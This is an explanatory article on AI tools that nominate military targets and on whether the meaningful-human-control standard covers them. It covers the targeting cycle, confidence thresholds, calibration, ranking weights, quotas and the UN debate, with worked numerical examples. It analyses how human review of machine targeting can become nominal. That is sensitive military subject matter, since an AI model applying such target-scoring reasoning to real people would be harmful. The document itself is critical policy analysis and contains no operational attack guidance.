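# Human control standards and AI tools that recommend military targets

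## What are AI targeting decision-support tools, and what is meaningful human control?

AI targeting decision-support tools are computer programs that armed forces use to find, assess and rank possible targets. They process data from sources such as satellites, drones and intercepted communications, and give military staff information, predictions or recommendations. A person then formally decides whether to attack. Israel has reportedly used two such tools, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza, and the United States uses the Maven Smart System.

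Unlike decision-support tools, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. States have debated these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Much of the debate has been about meaningful human control, the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. The standard developed around weapons that can fire without anyone's approval, and it is disputed whether it also covers tools whose output a person must approve. The answer depends partly on how an armed force gets from a general aim to a particular strike.

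### The targeting cycle

Military doctrines divide that process in different ways. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), condenses several published doctrines into a targeting cycle of four phases. First, commanders set objectives, such as stopping rocket fire from a certain district. Second, staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack. Third, in mission execution, forces locate the listed person or object and strike. Fourth, they assess the result. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. The decision to use force can originate in the first or second phase, before the strike in the third.

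Soldiers call the process from detection to strike the kill chain. A common military breakdown has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess the strike. *Autonomous weapons*, a post by the researcher Merel Ekelhof on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, follows an F-16 pilot through these steps on a routine mission to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have approved the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area from which the satellite-guided bombs can reach the compound, typically without ever seeing it, and presses the release switch at about the moment the bomb's computer suggests. The pilot does not gather intelligence on the target or analyse the law. Even with a crewed aircraft and no modern AI, most of the judgement about whether to attack this compound belongs to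 the second phase.

Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision-support tools can serve in all four, although Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting objectives is still mostly an aspiration. In the second phase, the tools propose targets and rank them by priority. During the mission, they can track a target someone has already chosen, for instance by alerting an operator when a particular mobile phone reaches a given place. Afterwards, they can help estimate the damage.

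### What the tools do

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions, and a single tool may have one of them or all.

- **Describe.** The tool filters and flags information. The UN's disarmament office, in UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a computer vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects in view but has no capacity to respond to them. In targeting, this might be a box drawn around an artillery piece in drone footage.
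- **Predict.** The tool forecasts what may happen, such as where enemy troops will move. A targeting version would estimate where a rocket launcher will be an hour after it has fired.
- **Recommend.** The tool proposes an action, such as striking a particular building with a particular bomb. A proposal to attack a particular person or object, sent to someone with authority to approve it, is a target nomination.

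Armed forces have used computers for decision support for decades. The older programs mostly follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, where the same input always gives the same output. Newer tools find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and how they get from input to output is often hard to understand. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in some reported uses the software appears to have weakened that role. The term is best read as describing the tool's formal place in the process.

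A tool's formal role in the decision determines how its errors can lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, it will attack that civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support tool causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for these tools must concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

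A drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 seems to have been of the first kind. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which relays an investigation by *The New York Times*, Russian operators directed the drone towards the station, and software on board then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. Three civilians died. If the software had only marked the tanks on an operator's screen and waited for the operator to decide, it would have been a decision-support tool.

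The same machine can fall into either class, depending on its settings. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which it detects and selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target independently. The use of AI does not separate the two classes either, since some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

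### One nomination, from sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to stop rocket attacks, and its staff have made "rocket launcher" a target category. A surveillance drone films a covered lorry beside a barn. An image model compares the picture with its training examples of launchers and returns a confidence score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence score shows how strongly the data match a target category.

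The software then draws on two other sources. Radar traced a rocket to the same square kilometre two nights earlier, and a radio of a type that launcher crews use has transmitted nearby. The software combines all three sources into one record (fused data) and raises the score to 0.86. The staff have set a confidence threshold of 0.80, so the lorry goes forward as a possible target. A second lorry scores 0.78, so no reviewer will see it unless someone looks for it.

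A score of 0.86 can be read as 86 launchers in every 100 such lorries only if tests on known cases have shown that the scores match real frequencies.

Next, the software ranks the candidates. Suppose it multiplies each score by a weight for military importance, and the staff have given launchers a weight of 3 and command posts a weight of 5. The lorry gets 0.86 × 3 = 2.58. A suspected command post with a score of 0.82 gets 0.82 × 5 = 4.10, so it ranks higher even though the evidence for it is slightly weaker. The ranking therefore depends on both the strength of each match and the staff's earlier judgement of military importance.

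The lorry appears on the screen of a reviewer, who checks nominations before anyone authorises a strike. She sees a still image, coordinates, the score, a suggested munition and an estimate of civilian harm. She looks at the image, compares the location with a list of hospitals and schools, finds no conflict and passes the nomination to a commander, who approves it. An aircraft crew receives the coordinates. Formally, two people have decided to attack the lorry, and either could have refused. Both also relied on a category, a threshold and a ranking that were in place before the reviewer saw the lorry.

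### Why armed forces want them

Militaries use these tools partly because drones, satellites and intercepts produce more material than analysts can read or watch. Software that filters this material can, at least in principle, leave people more time for judgement. Militaries also want to act faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds, and added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

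*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes that statement and gives the best-known figure on staffing. It reports that in 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure compares the labour used in two very different operations, nearly two decades apart, and doesn't show how many of the nominations were correct.

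Some commentators also see a humanitarian use, since software that maps water, power and other civilian infrastructure could improve estimates of the harm from a strike. However, Blanchard and Bruun point out that speed creates risk because more attacks can follow in quick succession, before anyone has obtained better information about the target. Armed forces value autonomous weapons for somewhat different reasons, which include their reach and persistence as well as their speed, and their ability to keep working where an enemy has cut the communication link to an operator.

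### Meaningful human control

The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate and developed the idea in a series of papers from 2013. In a passage that Ekelhof quotes, the group held that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the signal, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and moved to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Ekelhof found that by 2018 meaningful human control had gained more support there than rival phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", but states did not agree on what it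 meant. In its 2021 position, the Red Cross committee defined autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. It was still pressing for the same rules in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

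Meaningful human control still has no agreed legal definition. The latest UN text, a report that the expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by ..." (quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The report is less exact about the human role. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but objects that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons.

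Throughout the drafting, it remained unsettled how much control people should have, and when. The 2025 drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions that the group's chair asked states about it, including whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before the system selects a target, and which circumstances should determine the amount and timing. By the last session the wording had become "control and human judgment", as a Greek delegate noted in a UN transcript. In another UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. A government can therefore accept the phrase while denying that it adds any obligation. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to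 develop an instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

What binds armed forces in the meantime is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which limits whom and what they may attack and how. Three of its principles govern the choice of targets:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
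- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must take all feasible steps, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, to verify targets and spare civilians.

These rules apply to both kinds of system, but people apply them at different times. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it, and circumstances may have changed by the time it strikes. With a decision-support tool, a person can assess the particular target shortly before the attack, though they rely partly on information the tool has selected and displayed.

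## Does the human control standard apply when a person formally makes the decision?

Under the UN expert group's wording, a tool whose output a person must approve is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because a human intervenes. The tool may still need meaningful human control, depending on why people wanted human control over weapons and whether formal approval provides it.

### The light and the button

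The objection that merely pressing a button is not enough arose soon after the phrase "meaningful human control" came into use. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats in Geneva, gave the example of a person "in the loop" who "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and had no other information.

Article 36 (2016) made the example a premise and listed four requirements for human control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings. Someone must exercise judgement in time to act on it, and there must be accountability. An inspector could apply all four requirements to a list of target nominations as easily as to a missile.

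These papers show that a person's approval of an attack doesn't establish that the person controlled it, but they don't show that approvals of nominated targets usually fall short of control. Both papers are about weapons, and the person with the button knows only that a light is on, whereas the reviewer of the covered lorry has an image, a map check and a score.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that works on limits for robotic weapons, offers a more useful test. Its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* accept that a person might choose among targets a system suggests, if that person really deliberates about whether an attack is necessary and whether any of the suggested targets is permissible. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, says that quick, automatic reasoning concentrates on the evidence in view and ignores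 missing evidence, which is a reason to doubt that people will deliberate this way under pressure.

### The argument from purpose

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) start from three roles for the human that two of them had identified in earlier work on autonomous weapons. The person catches errors that the machine cannot catch, can be held responsible, and ensures that a moral agent takes the decision to use force. They use "extended meaningful human control" to mean the requirement that a person also perform these roles when using decision-support tools, where the person keeps formal authority but may be unable to perform them.

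AI tools that recommend military targets rely mainly on the human reviewer as a fail-safe who catches mistakes. A reviewer who has little time, cannot see how the software reached its output and works for superiors who reward approvals will rarely catch one. Her signature then meets the formal requirement for human control without providing the safeguard it was meant to ensure.

It is harder to judge whether nominal approval fulfils the other two roles of human control, fixing responsibility and preserving moral agency. In one sense even nominal approval fixes responsibility quite well, because a signature attaches a name to the strike. But the person named may have had no means of discovering the error, while the people who chose the confidence threshold are not identified. Amoroso and colleagues also describe a lopsided incentive, in which an operator who wrongly overrides the software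 takes the blame personally, whereas one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software. Whether nominal approval preserves moral agency is more contested, and depends on how much moral weight the mere power to refuse has.

The argument depends heavily on time pressure, which has two sources. In nuclear early warning, the pressure is inherent because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Even a very accurate AI detector may produce a rare false alarm, which could start a nuclear war, so staff must verify each warning. Verification could use up the extra time to think that advocates of AI detection hope faster processing will give leaders. If the software saved a hypothetical four minutes and verification took six, leaders would have two minutes less. The other source is superiors who expect people to keep pace with the machine, which is how Amoroso and colleagues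 interpret the press reports from Gaza. The argument is strongest in this second case because a commander could restore control just by slowing down.

They turn the argument into a rule by adapting the Red Cross committee's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The table shows their restatement of that position beside their own version.

| | Red Cross committee's requirement, for autonomous weapons | Reworked requirement, for decision-support tools |
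|---|---|---|
| People must be able to assess | Whether the design or the situation of use confines the weapon to legitimate military targets | Whether the tool has interpreted its data correctly, and what would probably happen if they acted on its output |
| People must be able to act | By supervising the weapon, intervening in time or deactivating it | By forming considered, well-informed judgements about recommendations and filtering the tool's information and advice |
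| Limits on use | On duration, scope and scale | None stated |

The reworked standard is hard to meet. In the lorry example, radar and radio data raised the confidence score. To judge whether the software had interpreted those data correctly, the reviewer would have needed to see the radar trace and the radio intercept, and to know how many other people in the area use that type of radio. She had only a still image and the final score, so her approval does not meet the standard, even though she did everything her job required.

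The empty cell in the table is a weakness. A reviewer with 300 nominations in a shift cannot form considered judgements about them, however good her screen is, so the Red Cross committee's limit on scale seems to need a counterpart. Still, a tool can meet the requirement if its reviewer has enough time, access to the sources and real freedom to reject a nomination.

### The Patriot at ten seconds

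Another reason to extend the standard to systems that recommend targets is that they differ little from systems that fire automatically. Suppose the radar of a Patriot battery picks up an object descending fast towards an airfield. The software works out its path, classifies it as a missile and selects it as a target. These steps, and any mistakes in them, are the same in manual and auto-fire mode, which differ only in whether an operator makes the launch decision. If the object is really a friendly aircraft, the software has misclassified it before the operator has anything to decide.

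If the operator has only ten seconds, she might need three to notice and read the alert, and four to check whether the object is transmitting a friendly identification signal. The remaining three are not enough to call a neighbouring radar unit, which would take thirty. She can confirm what her screen shows, but she has no time to obtain anything that might contradict it. With ten minutes, she could make the call and bring in information that the machine did not have, even though the mode, the button and her formal authority would be the same.

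Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, found that air defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to authorise force. Automation has also turned them from active controllers into passive supervisors, who may have nothing useful to do until they must suddenly act. Bode says such problems contributed to the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and to two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

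Even when the operator has only ten seconds, no interceptor launches in manual mode if the operator hesitates, whereas in auto-fire mode the system engages unless somebody stops it. The manual default protects a misidentified airliner, though it leaves the airfield exposed if the object is a missile. Even a hurried approval therefore has some value. But a Patriot operator gets ten seconds because the object may be an incoming missile, and that reason does not justify the same time limit for someone reviewing a building on a target list.

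*Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026) separates control, which it associates with the power to intervene, from judgement, which means working out whether the law allows a particular attack in the circumstances. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses legal protection only while doing so. To decide whether a man carrying a crate is taking part at that moment, someone has to examine what he is doing and what is happening around him. In Villar's view, a tool that matches features and produces a finished target profile removes that context, and so undermines judgement about as much as an autonomous weapon does, whereas a tool that only presents the information it has gathered leaves people free to assess it.

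Villar draws the line between software that displays information and software that proposes targets. The distinction is useful, but she treats the loss of context as inherent in any machine-made profile, when the loss depends partly on what information accompanies the profile. A nomination with an hour of drone footage attached could give the reviewer more context than an analyst would otherwise have had. A tool that only highlights vehicles in a video still influences where people look.

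### The power to refuse

However, a human reviewer can reject the tool's recommendations, so its mistakes do harm only indirectly. Blanchard and Bruun accept that this distinguishes such tools from autonomous weapons, but add that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how armed forces deploy the systems.

The value of having a person approve each target depends on how often reviewers catch errors. Suppose a tool nominates 200 targets, 30 of them wrongly. A reviewer with time and independent information catches 24 of the errors and lets 6 through. A hurried reviewer catches 3 and lets 27 through. An autonomous weapon with the same error rate would attack all 30 wrong targets. Both reviewers have the same formal authority, but the hurried one gets nearly the same result as the autonomous weapon.

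Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend the importance of refusal on different grounds. They object to autonomous weapons even if such weapons may one day follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, although shooting him would have been lawful. An autonomous weapon that attacks whatever it may lawfully attack does not allow for such a choice, and Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to make it as part of human dignity.

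Shany and Shereshevsky argue that decision-support tools still leave soldiers room to choose, since a soldier may trust the software on whether a target is lawful and still decline to attack it. Their argument requires only that the soldier be formally able to choose, not that the choice be free of pressure. Soldiers have always acted under orders, fear and the influence of their comrades, and courts still hold them criminally responsible. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore conclude that their case for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons does not apply directly to these tools.

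One answer is that meaningful control requires seeing the person about to be killed. Orwell held his fire because he saw the man holding up his trousers. A reviewer looking at coordinates and a score has the same power to refuse, but nothing on her screen is likely to move her to use it. However, much of modern warfare would fail this standard, with or without AI. Artillery crews do not see the people they fire at, and the F-16 pilot Ekelhof describes did not see the compound.

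Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is best read as defeating one ground for extending the standard, the protection of moral agency, but not another, the human's role as a fail-safe. A person can keep her moral agency and still be useless as a check on the machine. The fail-safe role concerns questions of accuracy and verification, which Shany and Shereshevsky set aside, though they say the legality of decision-support tools mostly depends on those questions.

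### Commanders and their staffs

Commanders have never seen all the evidence. Intelligence officers decide which reports to pass on, other staff draw up a list, and the commander chooses from it. Shany and Shereshevsky note that a commander may rely too heavily on intelligence officers as well as on software. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that AI that only describes a situation may influence a decision, but so may every other piece of information that a person considers. It is hard to see why software that ranks targets needs a special standard if nobody demands one for an officer who does the same.

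Part of the reply is that the law of armed conflict applies to the major, who is a person, and not to software. Article 36 stresses this, citing the jurist Marco Sassòli, and infers that people must make the legal judgements about each attack. The commander can also ask the major why a second lorry is missing from the list. Amoroso and colleagues point to research in which deliberately altered inputs led AI systems into mistakes that human perception would easily avoid, so a commander's experience of staff errors may be a poor guide to the software's. One faulty model can also repeat the same mistake across a whole list, whereas ten analysts will tend to make different mistakes.

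Most of these differences between human analysts and AI tools are differences of degree. An exhausted analyst may be unable to explain a hunch, and a well-designed tool can show its sources. The staff-work objection does show that a commander need not know everything personally, but Article 36 had already accepted that. Its 2016 paper allows information to come from wider human and technological systems, provided that it comes together at some point where somebody can make an informed judgement.

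That may never happen in the lorry case. The officer who set the threshold knows how many wrong nominations it is likely to let through, the reviewer knows what the image looks like, and the commander knows the mission and the munition. If none of them knows what the others know, nobody has made an informed judgement about the lorry. An all-human staff could fail in the same way, and it would then fail to meet the standard too.

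### The risk of blunting the standard

Some opponents of a wider standard worry that it could weaken the standard for autonomous weapons. For those weapons, meaningful human control supports the fairly simple demand that a person be able to intervene in the decision to attack. Decision-support tools range from programs that nominate targets to programs that draw maps, so any rule that covers them all has to allow for different degrees of control. If diplomats apply the same phrase to both, a government could argue that control over an autonomous weapon is also a matter of degree, and that a supervisor glancing at a screen provides enough of it.

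*Programmed to Obey* objects to autonomous weapons even if they outperform people, but it judges decision-support tools by how well they work. Using one name for both positions could make the objection to autonomous weapons seem to depend on performance too.

Leaving the tools out is also risky, because a government could then escape the rule by adding an approval button to a weapon. Villar thinks the turn to decision-support tools is an attempt to win public acceptance, because a human approver gives the impression that someone has taken due care. She offers no evidence about motives, and armed forces have ordinary reasons for wanting the tools, including the volume of surveillance data. But a human approver gives that impression whatever the motive for adopting the tools.

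The phrase has already spread to other fields. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, notes its use in medicine and in research on driverless vehicles. Koecke, in *Merging man and machine*, applies it to brain-computer interfaces that translate a soldier's brain signal into a command to fire, because one way of using them casts doubt on how much control the soldier retains over the decision. A person formally makes the decision in that case too. These uses are hard to connect with the phrase's decline at the UN, which Wood attributes to some states' view that it had become too political.

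The two requirements in the table have the same purpose but different content. A government could therefore accept the requirement for decision-support tools without loosening the one for autonomous weapons, which may avoid the difficulty.

### Command, judgement and the policy loop

Hepworth and colleagues would replace human control with "meaningful human command". They find "control" limiting because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage each one closely. Many Western armed forces say they practice mission command, in which the commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Meaningful human command would extend this relationship to increasingly capable machines.

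Mission command suits a lieutenant directing twenty drones better than it suits target nomination, where the software helps form the commander's decision before there is an order to carry out. Mission command also depends on trust, which the Australian doctrine used by Hepworth and colleagues ties to competence in the assigned task. A commander would therefore need evidence of the tool's competence before relying on it. Article 36's demands for reliable technology and accurate information address the same need.

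Villar prefers the word "judgement", which describes the reviewer's task better than "control" does. But the word is incomplete on its own, because a reviewer could correctly judge an attack unlawful and have no power to stop it. The UN experts' latest wording includes both terms.

Wood objects to the standard itself, arguing that meaningful human control is in effect a ban if it requires a person to control each attack as it happens. It would outlaw anti-missile defences that few people object to, and perhaps munitions that scatter several warheads over an area. He would instead look at what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", the setting of the rules a weapon follows, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, a commander can still control an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers by sending it where there are no building sites,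 or at night when civilian machinery is parked. The weapon then carries out the commander's will even though nobody supervises the strike.

This criticism of Article 36 is partly mistaken. The 2016 paper accepts that one attack may consist of several strikes on several objects, and the 2013 memorandum treats a small search area and a short time window as ways of exercising control. Wood proposes much the same remedies. His criticism applies better to Human Rights Watch, because he quotes it as concluding that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control.

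Wood judges decision-support tools to be worse than autonomous weapons. He calls them the archetype of "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over judgements they ought to make themselves. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think beforehand about the targets, the bystanders and the limits, whereas someone who receives a recommendation starts thinking after the software has already framed the question. Wood accepts that design and training can make a large difference, and that some of these tools may improve a person's judgement.

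Wood also considers the objection that a senior officer who sets a targeting tool's parameters is in the policy loop, much like a commander who sets those of an autonomous weapon. He replies that the two differ in kind because the commander must think through the whole engagement in advance. But that describes a careful commander, and an officer could choose a target category and a confidence threshold with equal care. If setting rules in advance can amount to meaningful control over a weapon, it can amount to at least part of the control over a tool, and whoever set the lorry's threshold at 0.80 exercised some of it.

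## Which targeting decisions are made before a person sees the list?

Before a tool can produce a list of targets, people must define what counts as a target, pick the data and examples that train the model, decide whom or what to score, set a threshold, weight the results for ranking, and decide how much of the ranking reviewers will see. Some of these choices are made when the software is designed. Blanchard and Bruun note that developers may have to settle general target types and models before an armed force deploys the tool.

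### The category and the examples

A target category turns a military or legal idea into something that software can detect. A "rocket launcher" is fairly easy to detect because launchers have a characteristic shape. A "member of an armed group" is much harder because membership isn't visible, so developers rely on traces such as phone contacts and movements. A tool might recommend someone as a target because his daily habits resemble those of existing suspects.

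Some target categories are also broader than others. A list of everyone with any role in a group is far longer than a list of its senior commanders, and may include people whom the law protects from attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite reports that Israel used to restrict human targets to senior military leaders, but from October 2023 designated all suspected Hamas operatives as targets. If the reports are right, people made that change, and it would have lengthened the list however well the software worked.

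The model then needs labelled examples, which are records of people or objects that analysts have already sorted into targets and non-targets. These can be scarce. Skynet, an American program, scored people on their travel and phone records to find couriers carrying messages for terrorist organisations, but there were few known couriers to train it on. A model trained on so few examples can easily learn an incidental feature. If most of the known couriers happened to travel between the same two cities, that journey would raise anyone's score.

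Skynet gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad, and wrongly identified him as a member of al-Qaeda. His travel and phone calls matched the suspicious pattern because he was meeting contacts and reporting the news. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, some people regard this as a failure, while others, including the US National Security Agency, thought the algorithm was working as designed. Both views are partly right, because the analysts were looking for couriers but the data could only show who behaved like one.

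Labels also determine what counts as correct when an armed force reports a tool's accuracy. If analysts label police officers as fighters in both the training data and the test cases, the test will count every nominated police officer as a success, and the tool will look more accurate than it is.

### Where the threshold lies

An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold. A territory has 500,000 inhabitants, of whom 25,000 are fighters. Software scores all the inhabitants, and staff consider two thresholds.

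| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Names added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 15,000 (60% of all fighters) | 22,500 (90%) | 7,500 |
| Others on the list | 950 (0.2% of all others) | 7,125 (1.5%) | 6,175 |
| Length of the list | 15,950 | 29,625 | 13,675 |
| Share of names that are correct | 94% | 76% | 55% |

The looser threshold wrongly flags only 1.5% of the people who are not fighters, but there are 19 of them for every fighter, so nearly a quarter of the names on the list are wrong. The average of 76% correct understates the effect of the change, because the first 15,950 names are the same as before and 45% of the 13,675 new ones are wrong.

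To get the list back to 94%, reviewers would have to reject 5,700 of the 7,125 wrong names, or 80%, without rejecting any fighters. Each fighter they rejected by mistake would increase the number of wrong names they had to find.

An organisation's error tolerance is the share of wrong nominations it accepts. In the example, moving the threshold raises that share from 6% to 24%, whether or not anyone records the figure.

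A threshold also implies a judgement about the relative harm of false alarms and missed targets. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a mathematical account of how people and machines share decisions, gives the human and the automated module separate criteria for calling something a target. These criteria reflect the values of the possible outcomes, which are usually not measured in money.

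The simplest version of this reasoning needs only three quantities. Let p be the probability that a person is a fighter, M the harm of missing a fighter and W the harm of nominating someone who isn't one. Nominating the person does less expected harm than leaving him off when

(1 − p) × W < p × M, which is the same as p > W / (W + M).

A threshold of 0.80 treats a wrong nomination as four times as bad as a missed fighter, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. At 0.50 the two are equally bad. In the invented territory, lowering the threshold adds 7,500 fighters and 6,175 wrong nominations to the list. That is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a wrong nomination is at most about 1.2 times as bad as a missed fighter. An officer could change the threshold without anyone ever asking her to make that comparison.

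The ResQu model assumes that the human can always engage something the machine has classified as noise, so she must be able to see it. With a target list, however, a reviewer who receives only the names above the threshold can remove names but has no practical way to add one. She can therefore correct some of the errors caused by a loose threshold, but almost none of those caused by a strict one.

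### Whom the software scores

The same threshold can produce a much less accurate list in a different population. Suppose the army uses its software in a second territory that also has 500,000 inhabitants but only 5,000 fighters. The strict threshold still flags 60% of fighters and 0.2% of everyone else. The list now has 3,000 fighters and 990 other people, so it is 75% correct instead of 94%, even though the settings and the software's ability to distinguish fighters from other people haven't changed.

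Extending the software to a new district is a significant targeting decision, though it may look like a decision about data. Software that relies on phone records scores everyone who has a phone and no one else. When an intelligence unit gains access to another network's records, it widens the group of people who can appear on the list, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

Narrowing the group has the opposite effect. If analysts first select 40,000 people they have some independent reason to suspect, and 20,000 of these are fighters, even the looser threshold produces a list of 18,000 fighters and 300 others, assuming the same error rates. More than 98% of that list is correct, but the 5,000 fighters outside the selected group never receive a score.

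### What an error rate or a score tells a reviewer

A reviewer working through the strict list may know that about six names in every hundred are wrong, but she can't tell from that figure which ones. The same is true of any figure that comes from checking a sample, such as the 90% accuracy that Israeli personnel reportedly found for Lavender.

Errors may also cluster. Suppose 1,000 of the 15,950 names belong to journalists, aid workers and others whose travel and phone use resemble those of fighters, and 400 of these names are wrong. The error rate is then 40% in that group and below 4% among the remaining names, though the list as a whole is still 94% correct. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using the word "bias" for such systematically skewed performance when it leads a system to treat people differently without justification. Bruun and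 Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, expect such bias to take subtler forms than policy debates usually suggest. A reviewer who knew about the cluster could spend most of her time on those 1,000 names, but the average accuracy of the list doesn't show her that the cluster exists.

Giving each name its own confidence score may not solve the problem, because a score, like the covered lorry's 0.86, is a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies.

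To check whether a model is calibrated, staff need cases that were not used to train it and whose true status they have established independently. They group these cases by score and count the fighters in each group. If 120 of the 200 people who scored between 0.80 and 0.90 were fighters, a score of about 0.85 has meant a probability of 60%. Staff can then convert raw scores into probabilities if they have enough cases at each level.

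Cases with a known answer are hard to get in war. Investigators may never establish who died in a strike, and armed forces have little reason to check the people who scored below the threshold. The cases that are available tend to be conspicuous ones, which are also the easiest for a model to score.

Calibration can also fail when the population changes. Suppose that in the first territory, where 5% of people are fighters, a score of 0.86 means an 86% chance that someone is a fighter. In the second territory, where only 1% are fighters, the same score would mean a chance of about 54%. The evidence behind the score multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by about 117 in both territories, but those odds start at 1 to 19 in the first and 1 to 99 in the second. Unless staff recalibrate the model, the reviewer will see 0.86 in both.

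A calibrated model also may not be useful. If a program gave all 500,000 people in the first territory a score of 0.05, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find a fighter.

Designers also choose how the score appears on the screen. A designer might replace the numbers with a green label for everything above 0.80, so that 0.81 and 0.99 look alike. Oktenli's opinion article *Military AI confidence you cannot see* argues that how a machine's confidence is shown to a person is a decision about authority, which the machine's builders make in advance. This slightly overstates the builders' control, since an armed force that buys the software can demand a different screen, but it will do so only if someone there has noticed that the label hides a choice.

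### Ranking and cut-off

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes an illustrative tool that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels, sources and estimated civilian harm for each. The list is more informative than a bare score, but its order still depends on the weights staff set, which can also determine which targets reviewers see at all.

The covered lorry had 2.58 points, with launchers weighted at 3. Suppose that 60 objects pass the confidence threshold that day, the reviewers have time for 40, and the fortieth has 3.00 points. No reviewer will look at the lorry, even though it passed the threshold. If the staff raise the weight for launchers to 4, the lorry gets 3.44 points and moves onto the list, displacing another object. Apart from any psychological effect that rank has on reviewers, changing the weights can therefore change which objects they see, just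 as changing the threshold can.

Quotas can have a similar effect. If a commander wants 100 new targets every day, staff will start with the highest scores and have to move down the ranking as those candidates run out. The lowest score on the list may be 0.95 on the first day and 0.70 a month later. The threshold has fallen, although no one decided to lower it. The only decision on record is the demand for 100 targets, which in a written order could look like a decision about output rather than about how much error to accept.

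### Who decides, and where the record is

Armed forces publish little about who makes these choices. Nadibaidze and colleagues say only that "a range of actors" chose the parameters of the systems they studied, in a setting that includes military doctrine. The division of labour below is inferred from how such software is built and used, and it will vary between armed forces.

| Choice | Who probably makes it | Where a trace would remain |
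|---|---|---|
| Target category | Commander and legal advisers, within the types that the developer has built in | Orders and target guidance |
| Training data and labels | Developer or vendor, with labels from intelligence analysts | Development files and contracts |
| Whom or what to score | Intelligence staff, depending on the data they hold | Data-access permissions |
| Confidence threshold | Intelligence or technical staff, or the vendor through a default setting | Software settings |
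| Ranking weights | Staff or developers, who translate the commander's priorities into numbers | Partly in orders, partly in code |
| Length of the list | Head of the targeting unit, or a commander who sets a quota | Work plans, if anywhere |

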